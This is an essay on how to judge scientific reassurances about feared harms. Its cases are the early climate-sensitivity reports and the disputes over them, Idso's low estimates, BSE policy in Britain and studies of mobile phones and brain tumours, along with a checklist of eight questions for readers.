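The makers of leaded petrol argued for decades that nobody had shown any harm, but the scientists who advised the American government on climate change agreed early that burning coal and oil would probably warm the Earth. They then had to judge how much the warming mattered, and that judgment could be wrong even if the science was right.

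Suppose a school board accepts a chemist's estimate that the glue in its desks will give 40 pupils asthma, but keeps the desks because it expects better inhalers to be on sale by the time anyone falls ill. Its decision depends on its own forecast about inhalers, which nobody has checked.

### The search for an overlooked effect

In 1979 President Carter wanted to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, which would release more carbon dioxide (CO2) than ordinary oil. His science adviser, Frank Press, asked the National Academy of Sciences how reliable the forecasts of warming were. Nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), met for five days that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts.

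Verner Suomi, chair of the Academy's Climate Research Board, wrote in the foreword to the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) that he had gone outside the board's membership in the hope of finding "unbiased viewpoints". Most of the nine scientists on the study had done little work on CO2 before, according to a newsletter of the time, *CO2 Newsletter, Vol. 1, no. 2*, reprinted by the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays. They considered only how well anyone could project the effect on the climate if CO2 rose on a known schedule.

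Charney's group examined processes that might keep the warming small, including changes in clouds and the heat the oceans absorb. They reported that they had "tried but have been unable to find any overlooked or underestimated physical effects" that would make the warming negligible or reverse it. In the more realistic climate models of the time, doubling CO2 caused 2 to 3.5°C of warming. The group allowed for the models' faults and estimated the warming at near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way.

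The nine scientists made an honest attempt to deflate the fear, and failed. They had no forecasts of their own to protect, and finding one large overlooked effect would have been enough. The journal Science ran its summary under the headline "Gloomsday Predictions Have No Fault".

The panel met for only five days, and the Climate Research Board itself complained that October of "hurried and irregular procedures". *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) quotes the complaint and adds that many climate scientists thought the models incomplete. But a second Academy panel met three times in 1981 and found no reason to revise the estimate substantially. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, still gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

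The World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago, so why didn't we act* (2019) goes further and credits Charney's group with a prediction that 40 years of warming have verified. The group estimated how far the temperature would eventually rise if CO2 doubled and then stayed at that level. It gave no dates and did not forecast emissions, so strictly it predicted nothing for 2019.

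The word "eventually" matters because the oceans delay the warming. The second panel's report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982), estimated that doubling CO2 adds about 4 watts of heat to each square metre, enough to warm a layer of sea 50 metres deep by 2°C in about 3 years. A layer of 500 metres would take 30 years, and the whole ocean would take 300. The panel expected subpolar seas to need about 25 years to reach even half of their final warming. While CO2 is rising, the warming so far therefore understates what would eventually follow if CO2 stayed at its current level, much as early death counts understated the toll of asbestos. Suomi had warned in 1979 that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

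### Sherwood Idso's quarter of a degree

Sherwood Idso, a physicist at a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Phoenix, Arizona, distrusted the models and preferred to measure. He looked for occasions when the heat reaching the ground had changed naturally, such as the passage from winter to summer, and divided each change in temperature by the change in heat. Several such comparisons gave him nearly the same figure. In 1980 he published the result in Science, and his sum can be set beside the one implied by the climate models:

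| Step | Idso | Climate models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra heat from doubled CO2, in watts per square metre | 2.28, at the ground | About 4, to the ground and lower atmosphere together |
| Warming for each extra watt | 0.113°C | About 0.75°C |
| Warming from doubled CO2 | 0.26°C | About 3°C |

Idso's estimate of the warming was less than one-eleventh of the models' estimate. Most of the gap came from his figure for the warming per watt, which was between a sixth and a seventh of theirs. The rest came from his figure for the extra heat, which was a little over half of theirs. He concluded that governments should not be too quick to limit their choice of fuels.

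His paper looked like careful deflation because it had numbers and relied on observations, and a separate calculation by Reginald Newell of MIT and Thomas Dopplick gave a similar answer. The 1982 panel examined both and found that the method could not be used to answer the question.

One fault was that Idso's comparisons ran over days and seasons, so they understated the eventual warming. The sea, which covers 70% of the planet, takes decades to respond. The panel also showed how arbitrary the results could be. Between noon and mid-afternoon the sunshine weakens while the ground keeps warming, so by Idso's method more heat would appear to make the ground colder.

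Idso also mixed up cause and effect. In 1981 he compared the Earth with an imaginary Earth that had no atmosphere. By modern figures, the atmosphere makes the surface about 33°C warmer and sends down about 340 watts of heat radiation per square metre. Dividing the warming by the radiation gives about 0.1°C per watt, close to his earlier result. But the air sends down that much radiation largely because it is already warm and moist. Most of the 340 watts is a result of the warming, so counting all of it as the cause understates how much warming each watt produces.

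Scientists call such consequences feedbacks. The panel reported that doubled CO2 alone would warm the surface by about 1°C in a simple model. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat and raises the figure to almost 2°C. Shrinking snow and ice add further warming by exposing a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight. Clouds could raise or lower the figure, and the panel called it premature to say which.

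Newell and Dopplick did allow for some extra water vapour, but they wrongly held the temperature and humidity of the air fixed when they calculated how much the tropical sea would have to warm before evaporation and other losses carried away the extra heat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sea loses 10 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air, and that CO2 adds 2 watts. If the air doesn't warm, the sea needs to warm by only 0.2°C. If the air warms by 0.9°C for every degree that the sea does, the gap between them widens by only a tenth of the sea's warming, so the sea must warm by 2°C. The panel also objected that Newell and Dopplick treated the tropics as exchanging no heat with the rest of the world.

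The two men cited the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung as evidence. Its haze dimmed the sunlight, but the temperature changed little. The panel answered that the haze had cleared before the oceans could respond, and that nobody had measured it well enough to settle the matter.

Syukuro Manabe and James Hansen, who had built the leading climate models, both sat on the panel, so it was not neutral. It did send its draft to the dissenters, who, according to the preface, "remain unconvinced". The panel's treatment of a third low estimate is better evidence of its fairness. Richard Lindzen and colleagues had changed how a model handled rising air in the tropics and got about 35% less warming. The panel accepted this as close to what similar models gave and said the subject deserved more study. It also recommended that scientists keep estimating the climate's sensitivity from observations, provided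 they used global data and long enough periods.

Idso's analysis gave precise numbers, but it was not careful. Every fault the panel found in his method made the warming look smaller, and he presented the result as an estimate of the whole effect. The physicists who showed that an atomic bomb could not ignite the air, by contrast, had used the value that made ignition more likely whenever they did not know the true one.

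### What the 1983 report accepted

In 1980 Congress funded Carter's synthetic fuels and, in the same law, asked the Academy for a full study of CO2, including its economic and social effects. The Academy formed a committee of nine under William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The committee included two economists, William Nordhaus and Thomas Schelling. Its report, the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983), was nearly 500 pages long and reprinted the main findings of the two earlier panels.

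The committee did not deny the warming. Its members wrote that they were "deeply concerned" and that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined". They called for much more research, including on alternative fuels, and suggested that gases other than CO2 might be easier to control first. They recommended no early change in the use of coal and oil. In the preface, Nierenberg described this position as "concern, but not panic".

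Several findings made delay look reasonable:

- **Emissions.** Nordhaus and Gary Yohe expected CO2 to reach 600 parts per million, about twice its level before industry, around 2070. Earlier forecasters had assumed that fuel use would grow by 4.3% a year for ever, which put the doubling at 2035.
- **Sea level.** The oceanographer Roger Revelle expected a rise of about 70 centimetres in a century, against earlier estimates of 144 to 217. A workshop he led judged it highly unlikely that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disappear in less than 200 years.
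- **Farming.** The agricultural scientist Paul Waggoner saw no harm to American farms in the foreseeable future, except perhaps a shortage of water for irrigation.

This was careful work. In the chapter on emissions, Nordhaus and Yohe complained that simple extrapolation doesn't show how precise a forecast is. They gave low, medium and high values to each of many quantities, such as population growth, and ran the combinations to estimate how likely each outcome was. British ministers could have used a similar range of forecasts for migration in 2003.

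None of these findings shows that waiting is safe. The committee needed another premise for that, and Schelling had supplied it in 1980, when he led an earlier Academy group on the social effects of CO2: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." Nierenberg and colleagues note that his chapter in the 1983 report largely repeated that group's conclusions.

People must be able to act on what they learn in time, as well as learn it quickly. The 1982 panel had written that much man-made CO2 would certainly stay in the air, and that the oceans would mask part of its effect for decades. If a country needs 20 years to become sure and another 40 to replace its power stations, it will go on adding CO2 for 60 years, and most of the gas from the first 20 will still be in the air at the end. The glue in the desks is a much easier case, because the board can throw the desks away as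 soon as it changes its mind.

Decades later, in his essay *Climate Change*, Schelling returned to whether uncertainty is a reason to wait. By then he thought it odd that people demanded certainty before acting on the climate when they paid for insurance against other uncertain dangers, such as terrorism.

In 1983 hardly anybody in government was proposing to limit CO2. The US Environmental Protection Agency published a far more alarming report two days before the committee's. It forecast warming of more than 5°C by 2100, yet it too recommended research and adaptation. The agency had calculated that a ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would hold the warming to 3.5°C, but rejected the ban as economically and politically impossible. A 1.5°C reduction is large, so the agency's reason for inaction was the difficulty of imposing the ban, which it had at least considered openly.

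### From the chapters to the summary

Few people read the full 500-page report. Jesse Ausubel, a member of the committee's staff, wrote a 90-page synthesis, which Nierenberg edited. A short executive summary preceded it, and The New York Times printed that summary almost word for word. Nierenberg explained in the preface that the members felt unable to judge the details of one another's chapters and jointly endorsed only the synthesis.

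A group under Gunter Weller used the past century's temperatures to estimate the warming from a doubling of CO2. If the preindustrial level of CO2 had been about 300 parts per million, the warming might be as high as 4.5°C. If the level had been well below 300, CO2 had already risen further without much warming, and the estimate had to be below about 3°C, provided that "other forcing factors did not intervene". Another chapter put the preindustrial level as low as 265. The report's executive summary said that the climate record made the lower half of the 1.5 to 4.5°C range more probable, but it left out the proviso about other factors.

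That proviso turned out to matter, because sulphate pollution from burning coal reflects sunlight and had been cancelling part of the warming. The omission may not have been deliberate, since a proviso is easy to drop when shortening a chapter. But the committee's readers got the reassurance without the assumption it depended on.

### Two histories of one report

Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell (2008), in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss*, argue that Nierenberg deliberately changed the report's message. They say that by 1980 scientists were moving towards agreement that CO2 was a serious problem and that governments should limit it, but Nierenberg thought people would adapt to whatever happened. In their account, he relied on the two economists, wrote a synthesis that played down the physical scientists' chapters, and took the most optimistic view wherever the evidence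 was uncertain. They link this to his conservative politics and his place on Ronald Reagan's transition team, and Reagan's officials did use the report to answer the Environmental Protection Agency. Their evidence is Nierenberg's papers at Scripps, a comparison of the chapters with the synthesis, and a hostile review by the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, who thought the whole report gave an impression of "let's cool it".

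Nierenberg and colleagues went through the same archive and reached the opposite conclusion. The first author is William Nierenberg's son, Victoria Tschinkel is his daughter, and Walter Tschinkel is her husband. Their byline gives a Nierenberg Foundation and a university address but not the family tie. Their motive is a reason to check their evidence, and much of it can be checked:

| Point in dispute | Oreskes, Conway and Shindell | Nierenberg and colleagues |
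|---|---|---|
| Why he became chairman | His politics and his link to Reagan | The board picked him in 1979, a year before Reagan's election |
| Why economists took part | He relied on them to play down the danger | Congress had asked for the economic and social effects |
| His view that CO2 resembled other problems | Shows he thought it unimportant | Comes from a memo about the difficulty of forecasting |
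| The "lower half of the range" | He put it in without evidence | It came from Weller's group |
| The outside reviews | The committee ignored Weinberg's criticism | Most of more than 20 reviewers approved, and one wanted a calmer report |

The family has the stronger argument on these points, apart from Weller's missing proviso. These points also show that the agreement of 1980 covered the physics but not policy. Charney's group declined to discuss social consequences. A report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Defense Department, had predicted 2 to 3°C of warming and added that "now is not the proper moment" for far-reaching action. Weinberg, the critic, had built his career on nuclear power and wanted the committee to recommend it.

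Their evidence that every member agreed with the synthesis is weaker. The minutes record no serious quarrel, and the preface reports "no major dissents". John Perry, the committee's secretary, told Oreskes in 2007 that he would not have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection. But he was recalling events from 24 years earlier and defending work he had managed. A scientist can sign a summary whose emphasis he dislikes without writing a protest. The family could not find the draft that the reviewers saw or the committee's replies to them, so nobody can trace how the reviewers' criticism changed the text.

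Two things therefore remain in dispute: how serious the physical scientists on the committee privately thought the problem was, and whether the report's calm tone came from Nierenberg alone or from the whole committee. The second question matters for Nierenberg's reputation, but much less for the quality of the argument. If all nine members agreed that the country could wait, they all relied on Schelling's premise about learning.

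### Arguments from future adaptation

In its most quoted passage, the committee wrote that people who moved had taken with them their "horses, dogs, children, technologies, crops, livestock, and hobbies", and that it was "extraordinary how adaptable people can be in moving to drastically different climates". bleu255's *1983 National Academy Report Changing Climate*, a critical web page, quotes the passage and remarks that it sounds less calming now that droughts and floods are driving people from their homes.

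People do live in both Alaska and Arizona, but that is weak evidence about warming, because those migrants chose to go, moved to places with a stable climate, and mostly found land or work there. A farmer who wants to move from a drying country to a wetter one may be stopped at the border.

Revelle made the same kind of argument much better when he opened his workshop on sea level in 1982. If the Antarctic ice broke up over several hundred years, he said, "we could no doubt adapt", but if the sea rose significantly in a century or less there could be "a real problem". He had named the speed at which adaptation might fail, and the workshop then tried to find out how fast the ice could break up. A second workshop looked for the limits of adaptation in farming. It concluded that farmers who depend on rain could probably adapt, but that those who depend on irrigation were in more danger because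 water would matter more than heat.

Any estimate of harm should include adaptation, because leaving it out exaggerates the damage. The chemist's estimate of 40 cases would also be too high if schools opened the windows. But an author who relies on adaptation should explain who will adapt, how fast and at whose expense. In his chapter, Schelling stressed that the world 50 or 100 years later might be very different and have very different problems. This is true, but that world might just as easily be worse at adapting as better.

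### How the forecasts turned out

People can now check much of what these scientists forecast. CO2 stood at about 339 parts per million in 1980 and about 425 in 2024. Warming depends on the ratio between the two levels, so this is about a third of a doubling. Each estimate of the effect of a full doubling therefore implies an eventual warming from that rise:

| Source of the estimate | Warming from a full doubling | Implied by the rise from 1980 to 2024 |
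|---|---|---|
| Idso | 0.26°C | 0.08°C |
| Charney's group, low end | 1.5°C | 0.5°C |
| Charney's group, best estimate | 3°C | 1.0°C |
| Charney's group, high end | 4.5°C | 1.5°C |

The world warmed by between 0.8 and 0.9°C, about ten times what Idso's figure implies. The comparison is rough, because the oceans have delayed some of the warming from CO2, while other greenhouse gases have added to it. But even if CO2 had caused only half of the rise, Idso's figure would have been five times too low. He kept to his argument, and in 1998 he estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the world by about 0.4°C.

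In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather, Henri Drake and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the temperatures that followed. A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because its author misjudged future emissions, so they also tested the projections after accounting for the actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences, and 14 passed. Hansen's best-known forecast, from 1988, passed this second test, although it had predicted about 50% more warming than occurred, mainly because he expected more methane and CFCs in the air than there turned out to be.

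ExxonMobil had good forecasts too. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) collected the projections its scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of them matched later temperatures, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the projections showed 0.2°C of warming a decade, close to the warming observed. In public, the company kept stressing that climate models were unreliable. Oreskes is a party to these disputes, but anyone can check the company's graphs against the temperature record. ExxonMobil rejects the charge that it misled the public.

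Alarming forecasts should be checked in the same way. The 1982 panel adopted an international estimate that atmospheric CO2 would reach between 410 and 490 parts per million in 2025, most likely 450. The actual level was about 427, within the range but below the middle. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency forecast that the sea would rise by between 48 and 380 centimetres by 2100. The IPCC's 2021 projections run from about 30 centimetres with very low emissions to about one metre with very high ones, so Revelle's 70 centimetres looks sound and the top of the agency's range looks far too high. Nierenberg's family is right that the committee's projections have held up better than the agency's.

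The premise about learning held up less well. Scientists learned quickly, and in 1995, twelve years after the committee reported, the IPCC concluded that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. But the world's yearly CO2 emissions from fossil fuels have roughly doubled since 1983.

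## A list of markers, tested on further cases

Much of the argument about the 1983 climate report concerns William Nierenberg's motives, and historians of asbestos and leaded petrol have searched company archives for evidence of motive too. Motive would be a convenient marker, since a reader can often find out who paid for an argument without understanding the argument itself. Its usefulness depends on how much motives change people's conclusions and whether an outsider can detect the change.

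### What a motive does to reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) distinguished people who want an accurate answer from people who want a particular one. Those who want a particular answer still look for reasons that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the answer only if they find enough of them. Because they don't notice how selectively they searched, they feel objective. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risks as serious.

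Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues measured the effect among professionals in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and misled some into thinking they were working for the defence and others for the prosecution. The experts then scored each offender on two standard tests of dangerousness. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. The researchers decided which side each expert was on, so the gap can't be the result of lawyers hiring like-minded experts. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May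 Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie says that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively.

But 73% is far from 100%, so we can infer little about one expert's score from who hired them. A motive can even improve an argument. Kunda describes an experiment about a hit-and-run accident in which a witness says that the car was green. When people judge how likely it is that the witness is right, they usually ignore how common green cars are, but participants who had to answer as the green car company's lawyer correctly took this into account.

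Motives are also hard to identify. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat it as an open question how scientists can distinguish motivated judgments from judgments biased by something else, such as prior beliefs. If psychologists struggle to do this in a laboratory, someone reading a fifty-year-old report is unlikely to manage it.

Funding is therefore a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't refute it. The check can start with the choices that would have helped the funder, such as which workers a study left out. A reader with no time to check can fairly trust a paid expert's conclusion somewhat less, though that is a guess based on paid experts in general. The same applies whether the money comes from a company or a campaign group.

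### Can readers recognise manufactured doubt?

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made the best-known case that they can in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They followed a handful of American physicists, Nierenberg among them, through disputes over tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate. In their account, the group used the same methods each time, stressing what scientists did not yet know and asking for more research before any regulation. A tobacco company had described the strategy in a 1969 memo that included the words "Doubt is our product". Hansen and Tickner suspect that such campaigns partly explain why critics have wrongly accused regulators of so many false alarms.

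It is suspicious when the same few people turn up as doubters in unrelated disputes. But their methods are hard to tell from those of ordinary science, because honest scientists also stress what they don't know and ask for more research, as the 1926 committee on leaded petrol did.

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried in 2015 to do without motive. They proposed that dissent does harm when four conditions hold:

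- Wrongly rejecting the accepted view would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks established standards.
- The dissenters accept risks to the public in order to spare producers.
- The producers and the public are mostly different people.

Idso's work on carbon dioxide arguably meets all four, whatever his motives were. But the proposal covers only dissenters, so it would have missed Kehoe. His view of lead was the accepted one for decades, and Clair Patterson was the dissenter.

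Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, also philosophers, argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no such test is reliable. Bad faith is hard to detect, and an insincere critic may still be right. Honest scientists also break standards and disagree about which ones apply. People can weigh risks to producers and the public differently without doing bad science. A test that mistakenly condemned honest critics would deprive scientists of criticism they need.

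This is a strong objection to any test that lets readers ignore someone. It is weaker against markers that only show readers which step to check, because an honest author loses little when someone checks.

### Eight questions

Each question below is about a step where the argument in an earlier case held or failed. A reader can answer these questions before anyone knows whether the fear will come true.

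1. Claim: which of the five claims (existence, size, date, cause and remedy) does the author dispute or defend, and does the author avoid treating an answer to one as an answer to the rest?
2. Looked: if the fear were right, what should people already be able to see, and has anyone looked?
3. Stated: does the author state the assumptions and the period that the answer covers?
4. Power: could the study or calculation have shown the harm if the harm were real?
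5. Baseline: is the group or period that the author treats as normal free of the suspected cause?
6. Data: can people outside the author's control examine the data?
7. Summary: do the caveats survive in the version that most people read or hear?
8. Mind: has the author named a finding that would change the conclusion?

The table scores 15 earlier cases. Y means a pass, ½ a partial pass and N a failure. A dash means the question does not apply or the record is unclear. The last three rows are warnings, and the rest are reassurances.

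| Case | Claim | Looked | Stated | Power | Baseline | Data | Summary | Mind | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition report, 1946 | Y | – | Y | Y | – | N | – | ½ | 3½ of 5 | Right |
| Compton's odds of ignition | Y | – | N | N | – | N | N | Y | 2 of 6 | Right |
| Automation commission, 1966 | Y | Y | Y | ½ | – | Y | Y | N | 5½ of 7 | Right for ten years |
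| RHIC review, first version | Y | Y | Y | ½ | – | Y | N | – | 4½ of 6 | Right |
| Koomey's group on electricity, 1999 | Y | Y | Y | Y | – | Y | Y | – | 6 of 6 | Right |
| Pew's projections, 2011 | Y | Y | Y | Y | – | Y | Y | – | 6 of 6 | Right so far |
| Leaded petrol committee, 1926 | Y | Y | Y | N | ½ | Y | Y | Y | 6½ of 8 | Wrong |
| Kehoe on lead | N | ½ | ½ | N | N | N | – | Y | 2 of 7 | Wrong |
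| British asbestos limit, 1968 | Y | Y | Y | N | – | N | N | – | 3 of 6 | Wrong |
| Idso on CO2, 1980 | Y | Y | N | N | – | Y | – | – | 3 of 5 | Wrong |
| Climate committee, 1983 | Y | Y | ½ | ½ | ½ | Y | N | ½ | 5 of 8 | Mixed |
| British ministers on migration, 2003 | Y | N | N | – | N | Y | N | ½ | 2½ of 7 | Wrong |
| Triple Revolution memo, 1964 | ½ | Y | ½ | Y | N | Y | – | N | 4 of 7 | Wrong |
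| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Y | N | Y | N | – | Y | – | – | 3 of 5 | Wrong |
| Charney's group, 1979 | Y | Y | Y | Y | – | Y | Y | Y | 7 of 7 | Right |

Excluding the mixed case, a cutoff at two thirds of the maximum score correctly classifies 12 of the other 14 cases. That is less impressive than it looks, because the questions were drawn from these same cases.

The two exceptions are Compton's odds and the petrol committee of 1926. By Bethe's account, Compton made his number up, but the air did not catch fire. The committee passed almost every question and still gave a false reassurance, because its members could not have detected a slow poison in two years, however careful they were in other respects.

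The power question separates the cases that proved right from those that proved wrong almost as well as all eight questions together. Of the six cases that failed it, five proved wrong. Of the seven that passed it at least partly, leaving out the climate committee, six proved right. The mind question doesn't separate them, since two of the four authors who named something that would change their conclusion were wrong.

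Having data doesn't separate the people who were right from those who were wrong either, but it seems to affect how long a mistake lasts. Idso's rivals could examine his method and reject it within two years, while Kehoe's mistakes survived for about forty years.

A sensible reader would therefore not add up the marks like votes. An argument that fails Power has not shown that a fear is unfounded, however well it does on the other questions.

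### BSE and British beef

British officials first acknowledged bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. It resembled scrapie, a disease of sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), which kills people. Cattle were catching it from feed that contained the remains of other animals. In early 1988 a senior official at the Ministry of Agriculture told colleagues that there was no evidence people could catch it, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

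A working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in February 1989. It thought the risk to people was remote, chiefly because Britons had lived alongside scrapie for over 200 years without catching it, but warned that if it was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". When the report came out, the Agriculture Minister, John MacGregor, repeated the warning to Parliament but called the implications only "serious", according to Hansard (1989). On 4 April an MP asked about the danger from cattle that were infected but not yet visibly ill. According to Hansard, a junior minister replied that Southwood thought any effect on human health "most unlikely", but did not mention what would follow if Southwood was wrong.

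In June 1990 the Agriculture Minister told the Commons that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone recount in *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000* that his own advisers had told officials the month before that nobody could justify saying there was no risk. The advisers had also written in a draft paper that no scientist could guarantee the safety of British beef. An official assured ministers that the "most potentially inflammatory" passages had been edited out.

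Southwood's report and the ministers' later statements score very differently:

| Case | Claim | Looked | Stated | Power | Baseline | Data | Summary | Mind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwood's report, 1989 | Y | Y | Y | N | – | N | Y | Y | 5 of 7 |
| Ministers on beef, June 1990 | N | ½ | N | N | – | N | N | N | ½ of 7 |

Southwood scores above two thirds, but his argument fails the Power marker, as the petrol committee's did. Two centuries of harmless scrapie are good evidence about scrapie, but not about a strain that has jumped to a new species. Experiments published in 1987 had shown that nobody could predict which animals such a strain would infect next. The absence of human cases so far also meant little, because these diseases take years to appear.

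The comparison with scrapie could also be tested. If BSE behaved like scrapie, it should not have infected animals that don't catch scrapie, such as cats. From 1990 scientists found that domestic cats were catching BSE from food. The ministry did not start the obvious experiment, feeding scrapie to cattle, until 1996, and did not randomly survey slaughtered cattle until 1999. It also owned the brains of all the infected cattle and was reluctant to share them with leading American scientists.

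Doctors began to find an unusual form of CJD in young people in 1995, and in March 1996 the government's advisers concluded that infected food was its most probable cause. The National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit (2025) had counted 178 British deaths from it by 10 February 2025. In 1999 one scientist thought the eventual toll could reach a million, so the most alarming estimates have also proved far too high. The controls that the government did introduce may explain some of the difference.

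The ministry's motive is still disputed. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that a ministry responsible for both farm sales and food safety put sales first. In 1988, MacGregor turned down his officials' proposal to compensate farmers for destroying visibly sick cattle, and asked where the offsetting savings would come from. They put the cost of removing the cattle known to be sick by then at about £1.5 million. A public inquiry that heard more than 600 witnesses concluded that the ministry did not favour farmers over consumers, but found that officials had given out information in a way "whose object was sedation". Readers in 1990 could not have determined what ministers wanted, but anyone with Southwood's report could see that it did not contain the claim "perfectly safe".

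The absolute claim also made it harder for officials to change course. In September 1989 they discussed meat that machines strip from bones, which could contain infectious nerve tissue. They recognised the possible danger, but saw that admitting it would make it hard to deny the danger of other tissues. According to the minutes, "It was agreed not to raise it." Someone who has claimed only that a risk is small can accept new precautions without contradiction.

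### Mobile phones and brain tumours

Mobile phones emit radio waves, and people hold them against their heads, so in the 1990s some began to fear brain tumours. Late in the decade, the American Council on Science and Health listed phones among its unfounded scares, saying there was no evidence of serious harm from routine use. That reassurance fails the Power marker, because few people had then used a phone for ten years. Hansen and Tickner, who put phones among the undecided cases, also noted that nobody had finished a study of children and that most research concerned older analogue phones.

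Researchers have since filled many of these gaps. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024), a review for the World Health Organization (WHO), covers 63 articles on people in 22 countries. It compares regular phone users with everyone else. The table gives the users' risk as a multiple of everyone else's, where 1 means no difference. Glioma is a common and often fatal type of brain tumour.

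| Group | Relative risk | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Glioma, all users | 1.01 | 0.89 to 1.13 |
| Glioma, users for ten years or more, least biased studies | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1.05 |
| Brain tumours in children and young people | 1.06 | 0.74 to 1.51 |

Some earlier studies had found much higher risks. Swerdlow, Feychting and colleagues (2011), in *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study*, thought that flaws in method limited the conclusions that could be drawn from the largest, which covered 13 countries. By contrast, *Ecological Analysis of Spatiotemporal Patterns in Brain Tumor Incidence* treats a series of Swedish studies as strong evidence of long-term harm.

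Most of these studies asked people with and without tumours how much they had used a phone in the past. A patient looking for a cause may remember more calls than a healthy person does. Researchers have compared such memories with phone companies' records, and *Use of Mobile Phones and Radiofrequency-Emitting Devices in the COSMOS-France Cohort* reports that the errors differed between patients and healthy people. Karipidis and colleagues note that in some studies that found no extra risk overall, patients had more tumours on the side of the head where they said they held the phone, and fewer on the other side. A phone can hardly protect the far side of the head, so patients were probably misremembering which side they had used.

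The fear can also be checked against national tumour rates. If ten years of phone use raised the risk of glioma by half, and nearly all adults had used phones that long, the national rate would have risen by nearly half. In the United States, rates of most brain tumours stayed stable between 2000 and 2021, while phone subscriptions grew to 361 million, according to *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use*. Karipidis and colleagues cite simulations for several countries showing that an increase in risk of more than half is incompatible with the actual rates.

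The 2024 review scores 7 of 8. It loses half a mark on Baseline because the comparison group includes people who used phones a little. It loses another half on Mind because the review team did not say what result would reverse their conclusion, though they had published their methods in advance, which limits how far they could adjust them to suit the answer.

Critics dispute the review. *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al*, by Frank, Moskowitz and colleagues, alleges serious flaws in it, and *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* concludes that the whole series gives no assurance of safety. The critics are right that the review does not prove phones harmless. Doctors find roughly six gliomas per 100,000 people a year, so a 13% increase, the top of the range, would mean less than one extra case per 100,000,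 which would hardly show in national statistics. The series' review of animal experiments, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, discusses how radio waves might cause cancer and warns that nobody can confidently apply the animal results to people without understanding the mechanism. The evidence therefore rules out a large effect on glioma, which was the original fear, but not a very small one.

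Both sides have an interest in the answer. Radiation protection agencies helped to write and pay for the review, and one of its critics, Lennart Hardell, led the Swedish studies it contradicts. Germany's radiation protection office (BfS) handled its own interest well. It summarised the review in its *Spotlight on “The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk”* (2025) but declined to evaluate it because BfS staff had been among the authors. The summary gives the relative risk of pituitary tumours as 1.16, apparently copied from another row, where the review has 0.81. The mistake makes phones look more dangerous, and it shows that a summary can differ from the body of a review by accident.

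### Mazur's search for the features of true warnings

In his 2004 book, Mazur counted how many of Lawless's 31 warnings had proved valid. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, he also looked for markers in the early stages of each warning, examining who raised the alarm, what biases its main sponsors had, and how journalists covered it.

Resources reports that valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, while mistaken ones came more often from government agents or campaign groups. Valid warnings were also more likely to appear on their own than amid news of other threats.

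These are tendencies, and Mazur does not claim they can settle which of today's warnings are true. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, the most influential of the 31, had neither feature. She wrote as a citizen, not as a research scientist, and her readers remembered recent scares over cranberries and the drug thalidomide.

It is also hard to be sure of a tendency from 31 cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of the 18 valid warnings came from scientific institutions and only 5 of the 13 mistaken ones did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, 67% against 38%, more than one time in ten. Mazur also found his features in the same cases he used to measure them, and the table of eight questions has the same problem.

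His main finding does badly on one small test, the case of mobile phones. The Swedish studies were ordinary research by scientists at recognised institutions, so by his finding their warning was probably valid, but later evidence has gone against it. Asking whether patients remembered their calls correctly would have been more useful than asking where the researchers worked.

### Hindsight, small numbers and imitation

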